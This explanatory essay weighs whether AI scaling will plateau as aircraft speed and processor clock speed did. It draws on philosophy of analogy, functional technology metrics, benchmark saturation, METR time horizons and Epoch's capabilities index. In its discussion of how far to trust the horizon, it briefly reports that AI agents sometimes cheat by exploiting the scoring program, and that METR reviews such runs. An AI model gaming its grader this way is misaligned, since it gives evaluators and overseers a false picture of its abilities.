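# Differences between AI scaling and single-metric technology trends

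## The argument that AI will plateau as earlier technologies did

Critics of many AI forecasts expect AI to plateau as earlier technologies did, and some expect it soon. A plateau is a lasting end, or near-end, of growth in a metric. The forecasts extrapolate from AI scaling, which means improving AI systems by increasing their inputs, mainly computation, data and model size, and which has worked well since about 2019. The critics argue that other technologies improved just as steadily before they plateaued. The top speed of aircraft rose for decades until the 1970s, and processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs per second, stopped rising in the 2000s. Both are single-metric trends, meaning that each tracks the rise of one measured property of a technology over time.

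In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI scaling to earlier trends in aircraft speed and processor clock speed in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They were responding to the view that language models would keep growing by many more orders of magnitude and might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any economically valuable job as well as a person. They wrote that no exponential trend lasts forever, and that it is hard to tell from the trend line when growth will end, especially if it stops suddenly. By their account, chip makers stopped pursuing higher clock speeds because the gains had become expensive and mostly pointless once other parts of the computer were the bottleneck, while the aircraft market came to value fuel economy over speed. They expected AI developers to make a similar business decision,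 after perhaps a couple more orders of magnitude of scaling or none at all.

They also had evidence about AI itself. Developers were already using most of the text that was easy to get, and even a transcript of all of YouTube, some 150 billion minutes of video, would by their estimate add much less text than Meta's Llama 3 model had already trained on. Customers seemed to want cheaper models more than bigger ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good. This evidence matters more to the argument than the historical examples do, as its bare form makes plain:

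1. Aircraft speed and processor clock speed rose steadily and then flattened.
2. AI resembles them in the respects that made them flatten.
3. So AI will flatten.

Few people would dispute that earlier technologies plateaued, though exactly what flattened is a separate question. The argument depends nearly entirely on the claim that AI resembles them. It also matters what "AI" means in the conclusion, because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about one way of improving AI, building ever larger models. They described the field's history as a ladder with long pauses between steps, on which large language models were the latest step and an unknown number remained. If model scaling stalled, the field might still advance by other means.

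### Weak and strong conclusions

The claim that AI will plateau has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that growth in AI capability will end some day. Almost nobody disputes this, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who concedes it in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* and disputes only the timing. But the weak version is of little use for planning, because progress could stop next year or long after machines have overtaken people at every task. Only the strong version contradicts a forecast of rapid progress. It holds that growth will end soon, or below some stated level, such as that of a competent human professional.

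Narayanan and Kapoor fall between the two. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would produce AGI, which is a claim about level, but they called the timing of a plateau fundamentally hard to predict. Later in 2024, news reports described trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and much of the industry began to talk as if model scaling were over. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called this premature and said that nobody could predict whether progress in capabilities would slow. This is consistent with the original argument, because if a trend line gives no sign of when it will end, a forecaster cannot use it to predict either continued growth or an imminent plateau.

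A team at the University of Pennsylvania went further and tried to read the plateau from the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took their measurements from METR, a research non-profit that estimates AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs for it, that the model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. METR had found the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019 and drew an exponential through the points. Ge and colleagues drew an S-curve instead, one that rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling. Its commonest form is the logistic curve:

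f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here f(t) is the quantity at time t, and L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. A larger growth rate k makes the curve steeper, so the rise takes less time. The midpoint t₀ is when the quantity reaches half the ceiling. Growth per month is greatest then and shrinks afterwards.

Long before its midpoint, the logistic curve is almost exactly an exponential with growth rate k. It lies 1% below the exponential when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at the midpoint. Measurements of AI capability scatter by much more than a few per cent, so it is hard to tell from early data whether a curve is logistic or exponential, or whether its ceiling is low or high. With a seven-month doubling time, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only about 23 months.

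Ge and colleagues put the midpoint of METR's series at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. This is a strong claim, because a quantity that has reached half its ceiling has at most one doubling left. METR, fitting the same family of curves, had placed the midpoint far in the future. Part of the disagreement comes from the fitting method. METR fits its trend by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. Ge and colleagues fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, so a handful of recent models with long horizons dominate the result. They fitted the curve to 15 frontier models and judged the fit on those same points. They acknowledge that comparing the errors of the two curves is not fair, and they present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth that forecasters should consider.

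Newer data go against the particular curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. The two statisticians criticise how METR converts results into horizons and propose different estimates, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would roughly triple in the eleven months after June 2025, whereas the fitted curve allowed less than a doubling. A logistic curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint would still pass through all the points, and no amount of past data can rule such a curve out. Ge and colleagues take much the same view, writing that whether AI gets another breakthrough as large as the recent one in reasoning is a question for people who know the field.

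### What makes a difference relevant

So the dispute is about whether AI shares the mechanism that stopped the other trends. The argument for a plateau is an analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its general form. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. Here, aircraft and processors are the sources, AI is the target, and the plateau is the further feature.

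Counting likenesses and differences is not a reliable way to judge such an argument, because many likenesses are irrelevant to the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives the example of "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments. The two relations share all their basic logical properties, but nobody would infer from the flocking of swans that congruent line segments gather in groups. Irrelevant differences are just as common. Aircraft are made of metal and language models of numbers, but this difference is not evidence for or against a plateau unless someone connects it to the reason aircraft stopped getting faster.

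The philosopher Mary Hesse asked for a causal link, within the source of the analogy, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over to the target. She also held that an analogy fails once somebody shows that the target lacks an essential property of the source. For instance, physicists had modelled heat on a flowing fluid, and the conservation of the fluid was central to that theory. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed by Hesse's standard. Paul Bartha later made the test depend on the particular argument. The person drawing the analogy first explains what connects the known features with the conclusion in the source, and a critic then looks for a "critical disanalogy", a difference that breaks this connection in the target. The disanalogies that matter for AI are therefore differences that bear on whether the cause of the earlier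 plateau also operates in AI.

The lesson for AI depends on why processor clock speeds stopped rising, and people disagree about the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed the plateau to a business decision. A reader of AI Snake Oil objected in the comments that chip makers had no choice. Transistors leak current as they shrink, because they no longer switch off completely, and power use rises in step with clock speed. By the early 2000s, faster chips were running unacceptably hot. The two explanations overlap, since heat is a large part of what made higher speeds expensive, but they suggest different tests for AI. If weak demand ended the rise, the test is whether customers will keep paying for more capable AI. If heat ended it, more demand would not have helped, and the useful comparison is with whatever physical limits AI developers face and the ways around them.

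A difference between AI and earlier technologies can also make a plateau more likely. The encyclopedia describes an argument that Mars could support life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer planet was more likely to have life because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, AI might need much faster growth in spending than processors did, which would make it plateau sooner.

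The argument also depends on which earlier technologies AI is compared with. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* discusses the general difficulty that an event belongs to many classes and its probability can change with the class chosen. AI looks due for a plateau if it is grouped with the top speeds of vehicles and the frequencies of chips. Someone who compares it with the useful output of the computer industry may expect growth to continue, because computing kept improving after clock speeds stalled. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that particular quantities have physical limits, but argues that where the thing people measure differs from the thing they want, progress towards what they want can continue after the metric stalls. Choosing between these classes is partly a judgement about mechanism, and there is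 no neutral list of comparable technologies from which to take a base rate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using an analogy to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously and using it to raise the idea's probability by some amount. The history of aircraft and processors is good reason to take an AI plateau seriously, because it shows that decades of smooth growth can end within a few years and that engineers and buyers may redirect their efforts when it does. But it makes a plateau more probable only if the same causes apply to AI. If AI differs from aircraft in the relevant way, one reason for expecting a plateau disappears, though AI may still have limits that aircraft never met.

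### How developers make and use a language model

Looking for a shared mechanism requires knowing what drives AI progress. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. Setting them well takes compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation, which developers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Data is the text, images and other material from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, adjusting its parameters, and choosing and cleaning the data.

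Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over a large body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed around 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Doubling both a model's size and its training data quadruples the computation required.

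Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as size, data and compute grow, and they call the formulas fitted to this trend scaling laws. These laws are a main source of the confidence that Narayanan and Kapoor attacked. They objected that a scaling law forecasts how well a model predicts text, while users care about what it can do, and that no comparable law predicts which new abilities will appear at the next size up.

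Post-training follows pretraining and shapes the model for use. Developers train the model on examples of good answers or on human ratings of its output. They also use reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This method suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was an early product of this training. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering.

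Inference means running a trained model. Each token it produces uses compute, so long reasoning uses more than a quick reply, and a user can use still more by having the model produce many solutions and keeping the best. Writing soon after o1 appeared, Narayanan and colleagues compared the model's written-out steps to a person working with pen and paper. They expected the largest gains in mathematics and coding, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and little gain where a model lacks knowledge, such as of the idioms of a language with few written sources. Bigger pretraining runs had needed only more of the same ingredients, but the methods for using compute at inference varied from problem to problem, so they expected progress to be less even and harder to predict.

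### The claimed differences

The first objection to comparing AI with earlier technologies is that AI progress draws on several inputs, such as algorithms and compute, that can partly replace one another, so a shortage of one need not halt progress. The reply is that better algorithms may depend on more compute, which in turn depends on chips, electric power and capital.

A second objection is that AI capability, unlike the speed of an aircraft or the frequency of a chip, has no known physical ceiling. Sceptics answer that the evidence for open-ended growth comes largely from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions on which no system can score above 100%.

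The remaining difference is that AI may speed up the research that produces the next AI. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) finds it plausible that fully automated AI research could bring rapid exponential growth in capabilities, but denies that automating research would be enough to produce superintelligence.

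## Which metric flattened in aircraft and processors, and which did not

Aircraft top speed and processor clock speed both stopped rising. Computers still kept getting better at the work people bought them for, but airline passengers cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as in 1960. Anyone who draws a lesson for AI therefore has to specify whether the metric that flattened measures a technical property, such as clock speed, or how well the technology does the work people use it for.

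Technology trends can be tracked with single metrics, such as clock frequency, or with functional metrics, such as computations per dollar. Functional metrics measure what users want from a technology, whatever design delivers it. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) describes how to build one by dividing the outputs that matter to users by a resource they care about, such as cost, volume or mass.

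Functional metrics have tended to grow steadily. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), Koh and Magee assembled more than a century of data on how well people could store, transport and transform energy, as they had earlier done for information. Capability grew roughly exponentially, by 19–37% a year for information and 3–13% for energy. They found no clear saturation, even where one technology displaced another. Market saturation doesn't seem to stall performance either. In *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), Woo and Magee followed 18 products, including the car and the personal computer, and found that the underlying technologies kept improving after adoption slowed.

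This is weaker evidence against plateaus than it looks, because researchers choose the functional metric, and anyone choosing after the fact can nearly always find one that is still rising. A fairer test is whether buyers kept getting more of what they were paying for before the stall.

### Processors

Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion cycles per second, in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. Clock speeds had less than doubled in those two decades, after doubling about every two years in the 1990s.

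The usual explanation is heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = C V² f

where C is the electrical capacitance that the circuit has to charge, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. A higher frequency generally needs a higher voltage. If the two have to rise in proportion, doubling the clock speed multiplies the power, and so the heat, by eight. Putting two processing units, or cores, on the chip at the old speed only doubles it. Transistors were still shrinking, so chip makers had room for more cores.

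According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, the number of operations per second that a graphics processing unit (GPU) can perform has doubled roughly every two years, mainly because of smaller transistors and more cores. GPUs have thousands of small cores, and developers train most large AI models on them or on similar chips. The article also reports that peak operations per second grew 90,000-fold over 20 years. This doesn't match the doubling rate, which implies growth of about 1,000-fold, but even the lower figure is far larger than the change in clock speed. Specialised design also contributed. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip for machine learning, performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100 GPU, although it was made with an older manufacturing process.

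Asterisk instead attributes the clock-speed stall to transistor gates having become too narrow to shrink further. Under either explanation, the limit applies to how fast one switch can flip, and chip makers can still have more switches flip at once.

If a tenth of a program's work has to happen in strict sequence, no number of extra cores can make the program more than ten times faster. People who ran such programs had been getting an automatic improvement with every new processor, and that largely ended. AI training benefited more from extra cores because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides well among them.

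### Aircraft

The first official airspeed record, in 1906, was 41 km/h. A piston-engined Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h in 1939, and a jet, the Gloster Meteor, took the record to 976 km/h in 1945. Faster jets followed until the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird flew at 3,530 km/h on 28 July 1976. The record had grown by an average of 6.6% a year for seventy years, but nobody has broken it since.

The speed record that has stood since 1976 is for crewed aircraft with air-breathing jet engines. Other aircraft have flown faster. The Lockheed X-7, an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, flew at about 4,600 km/h in the 1950s. An American pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Astral Codex Ten says that three or four generations of engine each improved until they met their limits, that the last of them, the ramjet, reached its limit at about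 3,500 km/h, and that there was no economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The point about will is sound, but the X-7's speed makes the engine limit doubtful.

Physics made each further gain in speed harder. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying twice as fast through the same air takes about four times the thrust and eight times the power. Air also heats up as the aircraft brings it to a stop. At cruising altitude, the hottest parts of the skin approach 120°C at twice the speed of sound, and about 420°C at the SR-71's record speed. The SR-71's builders used titanium because ordinary aluminium alloys would have weakened in that heat. Flying higher, where the air is thinner, reduces drag but barely lowers the skin temperature, and a better engine doesn't lower it at all.

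Airliners' cruising speed is a better guide than record top speed to what the industry gave its customers, since few people have any use for a record-breaking aircraft. Cruising speed also flattened earlier. The Boeing 707, introduced in 1958, and the Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, both cruise at roughly 900 km/h. Drag climbs steeply as an aircraft nears the speed of sound, so airlines fly just below it. Engineers were able to build a faster airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours instead of seven. But it burned far more fuel per passenger, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Too few people would pay the fares, and no airline has flown a supersonic successor.

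Passengers want shorter journeys and do not mind which design provides them. Cruising speed is therefore at least part of a functional metric, and it has been flat for more than sixty years while other parts kept improving. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reproduces Benson and Magee's estimates that aircraft transport improved by 12.2% a year and processors by 36.3%. No measure of speed alone rose by 12% a year after the 1970s, so the aircraft figure must reflect other things, such as load or cost. A combined metric like this can rise steadily while the component that a particular traveller cares about stays flat.

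### Whether developers will leave a metric that has hit its limit

In an Effective Altruism Forum essay, David Manheim distinguishes what people measure from what they want, using chips as an example. Computer makers and their customers never wanted densely packed transistors for their own sake. When density fell behind its old trend in the 2010s, they pursued improvements that did not face the same limit. Manheim argues that AI developers likewise want useful systems, not high test scores. If one measure of progress stalls, they will probably find another way to make their systems more useful, and observers may need a new metric to see the improvement.

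Sources disagree about which processor metrics kept improving. Manheim includes the cost per transistor among them. Asterisk reports almost the reverse, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. In those figures, the number of transistors per chip kept rising, but the cost of each stopped falling in 2011. Chips became more capable on both accounts, so the argument still holds, but it seems hard to know in advance which metric will keep improving.

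Airliners are a harder case for Manheim. Aircraft makers had strong commercial reasons to offer shorter journeys, and the British and French governments paid to develop Concorde. When speed became too expensive, the industry turned to cheaper seats, which its customers also valued, as Manheim would expect. But anyone who predicted in 1960 that flight times would keep falling because the industry pursues what is useful to customers would have been wrong ever since.

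The chip industry could abandon clock speed as a target because hardly anyone wanted gigahertz for its own sake. Passengers do want shorter journeys, so abandoning that goal meant trading one benefit for another. Manheim's argument therefore gives good reason to expect developers to get around a stalled metric that is only a means to an end, provided that customers will pay for the alternative. It gives much less reason to expect continued progress toward any particular goal.

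### Several inputs, and where the limit acts

Aircraft progress also had several inputs, which casts doubt on the common argument that AI is different because its progress has several. Engineers improved engines, materials, fuel and aerodynamics, and changed the type of engine when the old one reached its limit. These improvements raised the speed record for seventy years, but it still stopped rising.

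The difference that matters is therefore whether the limit acts on the output itself or only on one way of producing it, not the number of inputs. Drag and heating act on speed itself, so they affect an aircraft whatever engine, fuel or alloy it uses. The heat of a fast clock limits only one way of producing computations, and chip makers could also run more cores side by side.

Whether a metric counts as an output depends on the level of description. Clock frequency is the output of a circuit designer's work and an input to computing. Similarly, aircraft speed is an input to meeting somebody on another continent, and a video call serves some of the same purpose without an aircraft. One can always avoid a plateau by choosing a more general goal, but this is legitimate only if the people who paid for the old output would accept the new one in its place. Many programmers accepted extra cores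 instead of higher clock frequencies, but a passenger who wants to be in New York by lunchtime does not accept a cheaper ticket instead of a faster flight.

### Parts that depend on one another

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a study that reached its journal form in 2011, give a more precise reason why counting inputs is unhelpful. Their mathematical model represents a technology as n components, each with a cost. Changing one component affects d components in all, itself and d − 1 others. Innovation is trial and error:

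1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for every component that depends on it.
3. Keep the change if the total cost of that group falls, and otherwise discard it.

After many attempts t, the cost of the whole technology follows a power law:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Suppose γ, the difficulty of improving a single component, equals 1. If the components are independent (d = 1), doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If each change affects three components (d = 3), doubling the attempts lowers the cost by only about 20%, and halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts. Because a change has to work for the whole group at once, the chance that a random redesign will improve the group shrinks with the d-th power of its cost as it gets cheaper.

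Adding components delays the start of the long-run trend but does not change its slope, because the number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. An aircraft with many inputs can improve slowly because those inputs depend on one another. For example, a heavier engine needs a stronger wing, which adds weight and drag.

In real designs, some components affect more of their neighbours than others do. The component that is hardest to improve then accounts for a growing share of the total cost, and progress comes in rare, large steps separated by long pauses. A pause can look like a plateau while it lasts.

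Whitney (2002), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, explains why the parts of an aircraft affect one another more than the parts of a chip do. He estimates that about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts in three years, while an airplane with the same number might take 5,000 people five years. A chip processes information at very low power, so its elements hardly disturb one another, and designers can test each element once and reuse it anywhere. Machines such as jet engines carry so much power that their side effects, including vibration, heat and metal fatigue, are as strong as their intended effects. Each part also does several jobs to save weight. Whitney adds that packing too many hot elements close together can cause problems for a whole chip. The clock-speed stall is consistent with his explanation, because it came when heat had made chips behave a little more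 like high-power machines.

Basnet and Magee tested whether technologies with more entangled parts improve more slowly, using 27 technology fields. In the 100 most-cited patents of each field, they counted six words that tend to signal trouble between parts, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Aircraft patents had the highest count. Fields with fewer such words improved faster, with a correlation of 0.56, which would account for about a third of the variation in rates. Word counts are a crude measure of how parts interact, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) still described complexity as a conjectured cause of the differences in improvement rates.

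The model of McNerney and colleagues also sets no limit on improvement. Progress per attempt slows but never ends, and if the number of attempts grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially. The model can help explain why aircraft improve more slowly than chips, but not why the speed record stopped rising. It also assumes that innovators try changes at random and that the pattern of dependence among a product's parts stays fixed. In practice, engineers learn from earlier attempts and sometimes redesign a product so that its parts interfere less.

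AI is hard to place on this scale. Training adjusts all of a language model's parameters together, so the model is not an assembly of separate parts as a chip is. The work of producing a model is easier to divide. For example, a chip maker can sell a faster processor without knowing which model will run on it. How far one input can make up for another is a separate question.

### The level of description for AI

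Narayanan and Kapoor drew their comparison with model scaling, and model size is a component metric. Customers do not pay for parameters, just as computer buyers did not pay for gigahertz. A functional metric, covering which tasks a system can complete, how reliably and at what cost, is better suited to judging whether AI will stop short of a competent professional. Existing benchmarks capture this only in part. Evidence that models have stopped growing does little to show that functional capability has plateaued, unless developers also lack other ways to improve models.

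A functional metric for AI could still flatten, as cruising speed did, because some limit might act on capability itself or customers might decide that further capability was not worth its price. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that customers seemed to prefer cheaper models to bigger ones, which is some evidence for the second possibility and resembles the airliner case more than the processor case. The evidence would be stronger if customers also turned down more capable models that could do work the cheaper ones could not.

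The choice of level can greatly change a forecast, even for something as measurable as training compute. Asterisk calculated that the compute used to train the largest models would grow 631-fold by 2030 if the trend of the preceding years continued. But chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, had grown only 30-fold in 20 years. If developers did not let this waiting time more than double, compute could grow only threefold by 2030, which the article likened to getting GPT-5 in 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The release does not refute the calculation, because a product name does not measure compute, but it does show how little a forecast for one component may reveal about when a better product will arrive. The article also listed ways around the bottleneck,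 including stacked memory and FlashAttention, a method of calculation that reads from memory less often and tripled the training speed of GPT-2.

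## Bounded benchmarks and open-ended capability scales

A functional metric for AI has to come from tests, and most tests give a score between 0 and 100%. Such a score must flatten as it nears 100%, even if the underlying ability keeps improving. When scores on a benchmark level off, it therefore matters how far below 100% they are.

### Steady ability on a bounded test

Suppose that a model's ability rises by one unit a year and that its score on a test is

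score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − 3)))

This is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 100%. The model gets half the questions right when its ability is 3.

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 6 | 95% | 7 points |

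Ability grows evenly throughout, but the yearly gain in the score shrinks from 23 points to 7 after the midpoint, and is less than a fifth of a point between years 9 and 10. If ability rose by two units a year from year 3 onwards, the score would flatten sooner, with gains of 38, 10 and 1.6 points over the next three years. The score also shows little improvement in the early years because the test is too hard, which makes the later rise look like a sudden take-off.

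An analyst can in principle undo the distortion by converting each score p into its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which in this example rises by exactly one a year. But the conversion is unreliable near the top, where it depends on a handful of questions. On a test with 43 questions, one more correct answer around the midpoint corresponds to about a month of progress in the example. Going from 41 correct answers to 42 corresponds to almost nine months, and the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite. Faulty questions also limit the highest score a system can earn by answering correctly. If three of the 43 have wrong answer keys, a system that answers every question correctly scores 93%, and so does any more capable system.

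### Two tests that ran out of room

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The current version has 43 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at the launch in July 2025 at about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the test can no longer distinguish between the best systems. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch replaced the original set of 50 problems with a corrected one in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

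Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, rose toward the maximum even faster. The benchmark requires an AI agent to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all the environments. By the foundation's figures, the best model scored 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move so that the foundation can compare models from different companies fairly, while the other harness let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

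The like-for-like rise is therefore from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. The test is so hard that it could hardly have registered earlier models' progress, so the rise may look more sudden than it was. With the more generous harness, later models can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point, so their scores will stay nearly flat however capable they become.

Benchmark developers respond by writing harder tests. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, scores on a new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they can't be joined into a long-term trend line. To tell whether AI progress is slowing, forecasters need a scale that covers both weak and strong models and has no fixed top.

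### How METR builds the time horizon

METR's answer was to measure the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time a person needs for it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The shortest take a person a second or so, and some of the longer ones are research problems that occupy an expert for a working day.
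2. Pay skilled people to attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where no reliable times exist.
3. Run the AI agent on each task six times.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the agent's successes, with success less likely as tasks get longer.
5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

Ge and colleagues give the equation for the curve, which simplifies to

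p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate cannot exceed 100%, but h can grow as long as there are longer tasks to try.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

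These points rise faster than the seven-month doubling that METR first reported for the years since 2019. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though it later corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the recent values. Estimates from later in 2026 are closer to four months. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measured models on much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially. So the trend on this scale shows no plateau.

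### How far to trust the horizon

The time horizon has no fixed maximum, but the length of METR's tasks limits how far it can be measured reliably. Before the November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve precisely, so saturation appears as a wider margin of error instead of a flat line. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks included only 19 software problems longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Lee concluded that nobody could say whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

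The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a shallow curve, with a β of about 0.6. Leaving an agent unsupervised requires a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%. Extending the same curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds, though this is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

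A shallow curve also makes the estimate sensitive to a few results. With a β of 0.6, raising success on 16-hour tasks from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the horizon, from 16 hours to 32. If there are 19 long tasks, that means succeeding on about two more. The actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which dampens the effect, but decisions about individual runs still matter. Agents sometimes cheat by exploiting the program that scores them, so METR searches for such runs, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them. If the doubtful runs are concentrated among the longest tasks, a stricter or more lenient rule on cheating can change a leading model's horizon by a large factor.

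The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks, where mistakes have few consequences and no other agents are involved. Such flaws could badly distort the horizons without changing the trend. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the line on the chart would move up without getting steeper. The pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by including the uncertainty in the human times throughout the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

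ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would grow with task length and so change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones would have. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

The pace of growth in AI capability is thus better established than the level. This helps in judging whether AI is slowing, but not whether it will stop short of a competent professional's ability, which depends on the level.

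### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes a different route to an open-ended scale. Instead of timing people, it combines the scores of many models on many existing benchmarks:

1. Gather every available score, one for each pairing of a model with a benchmark.
2. Assume that each score follows 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.
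3. Find the values of C, D and a that together come closest to reproducing all the scores.
4. Fix the units by setting two models to chosen values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The worked example earlier in this section is a single benchmark of this kind, with D equal to 3 and a equal to 1. The index avoids saturation by relying on overlap. A weak model and a strong one don't have to be tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of models and benchmarks connects them. When one benchmark saturates, the index can use a harder one with a higher D, so C can keep rising.

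According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch's September 2026 figures show the best score rising 14 points a year since September 2024, with no slowdown toward the end of that period. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier.

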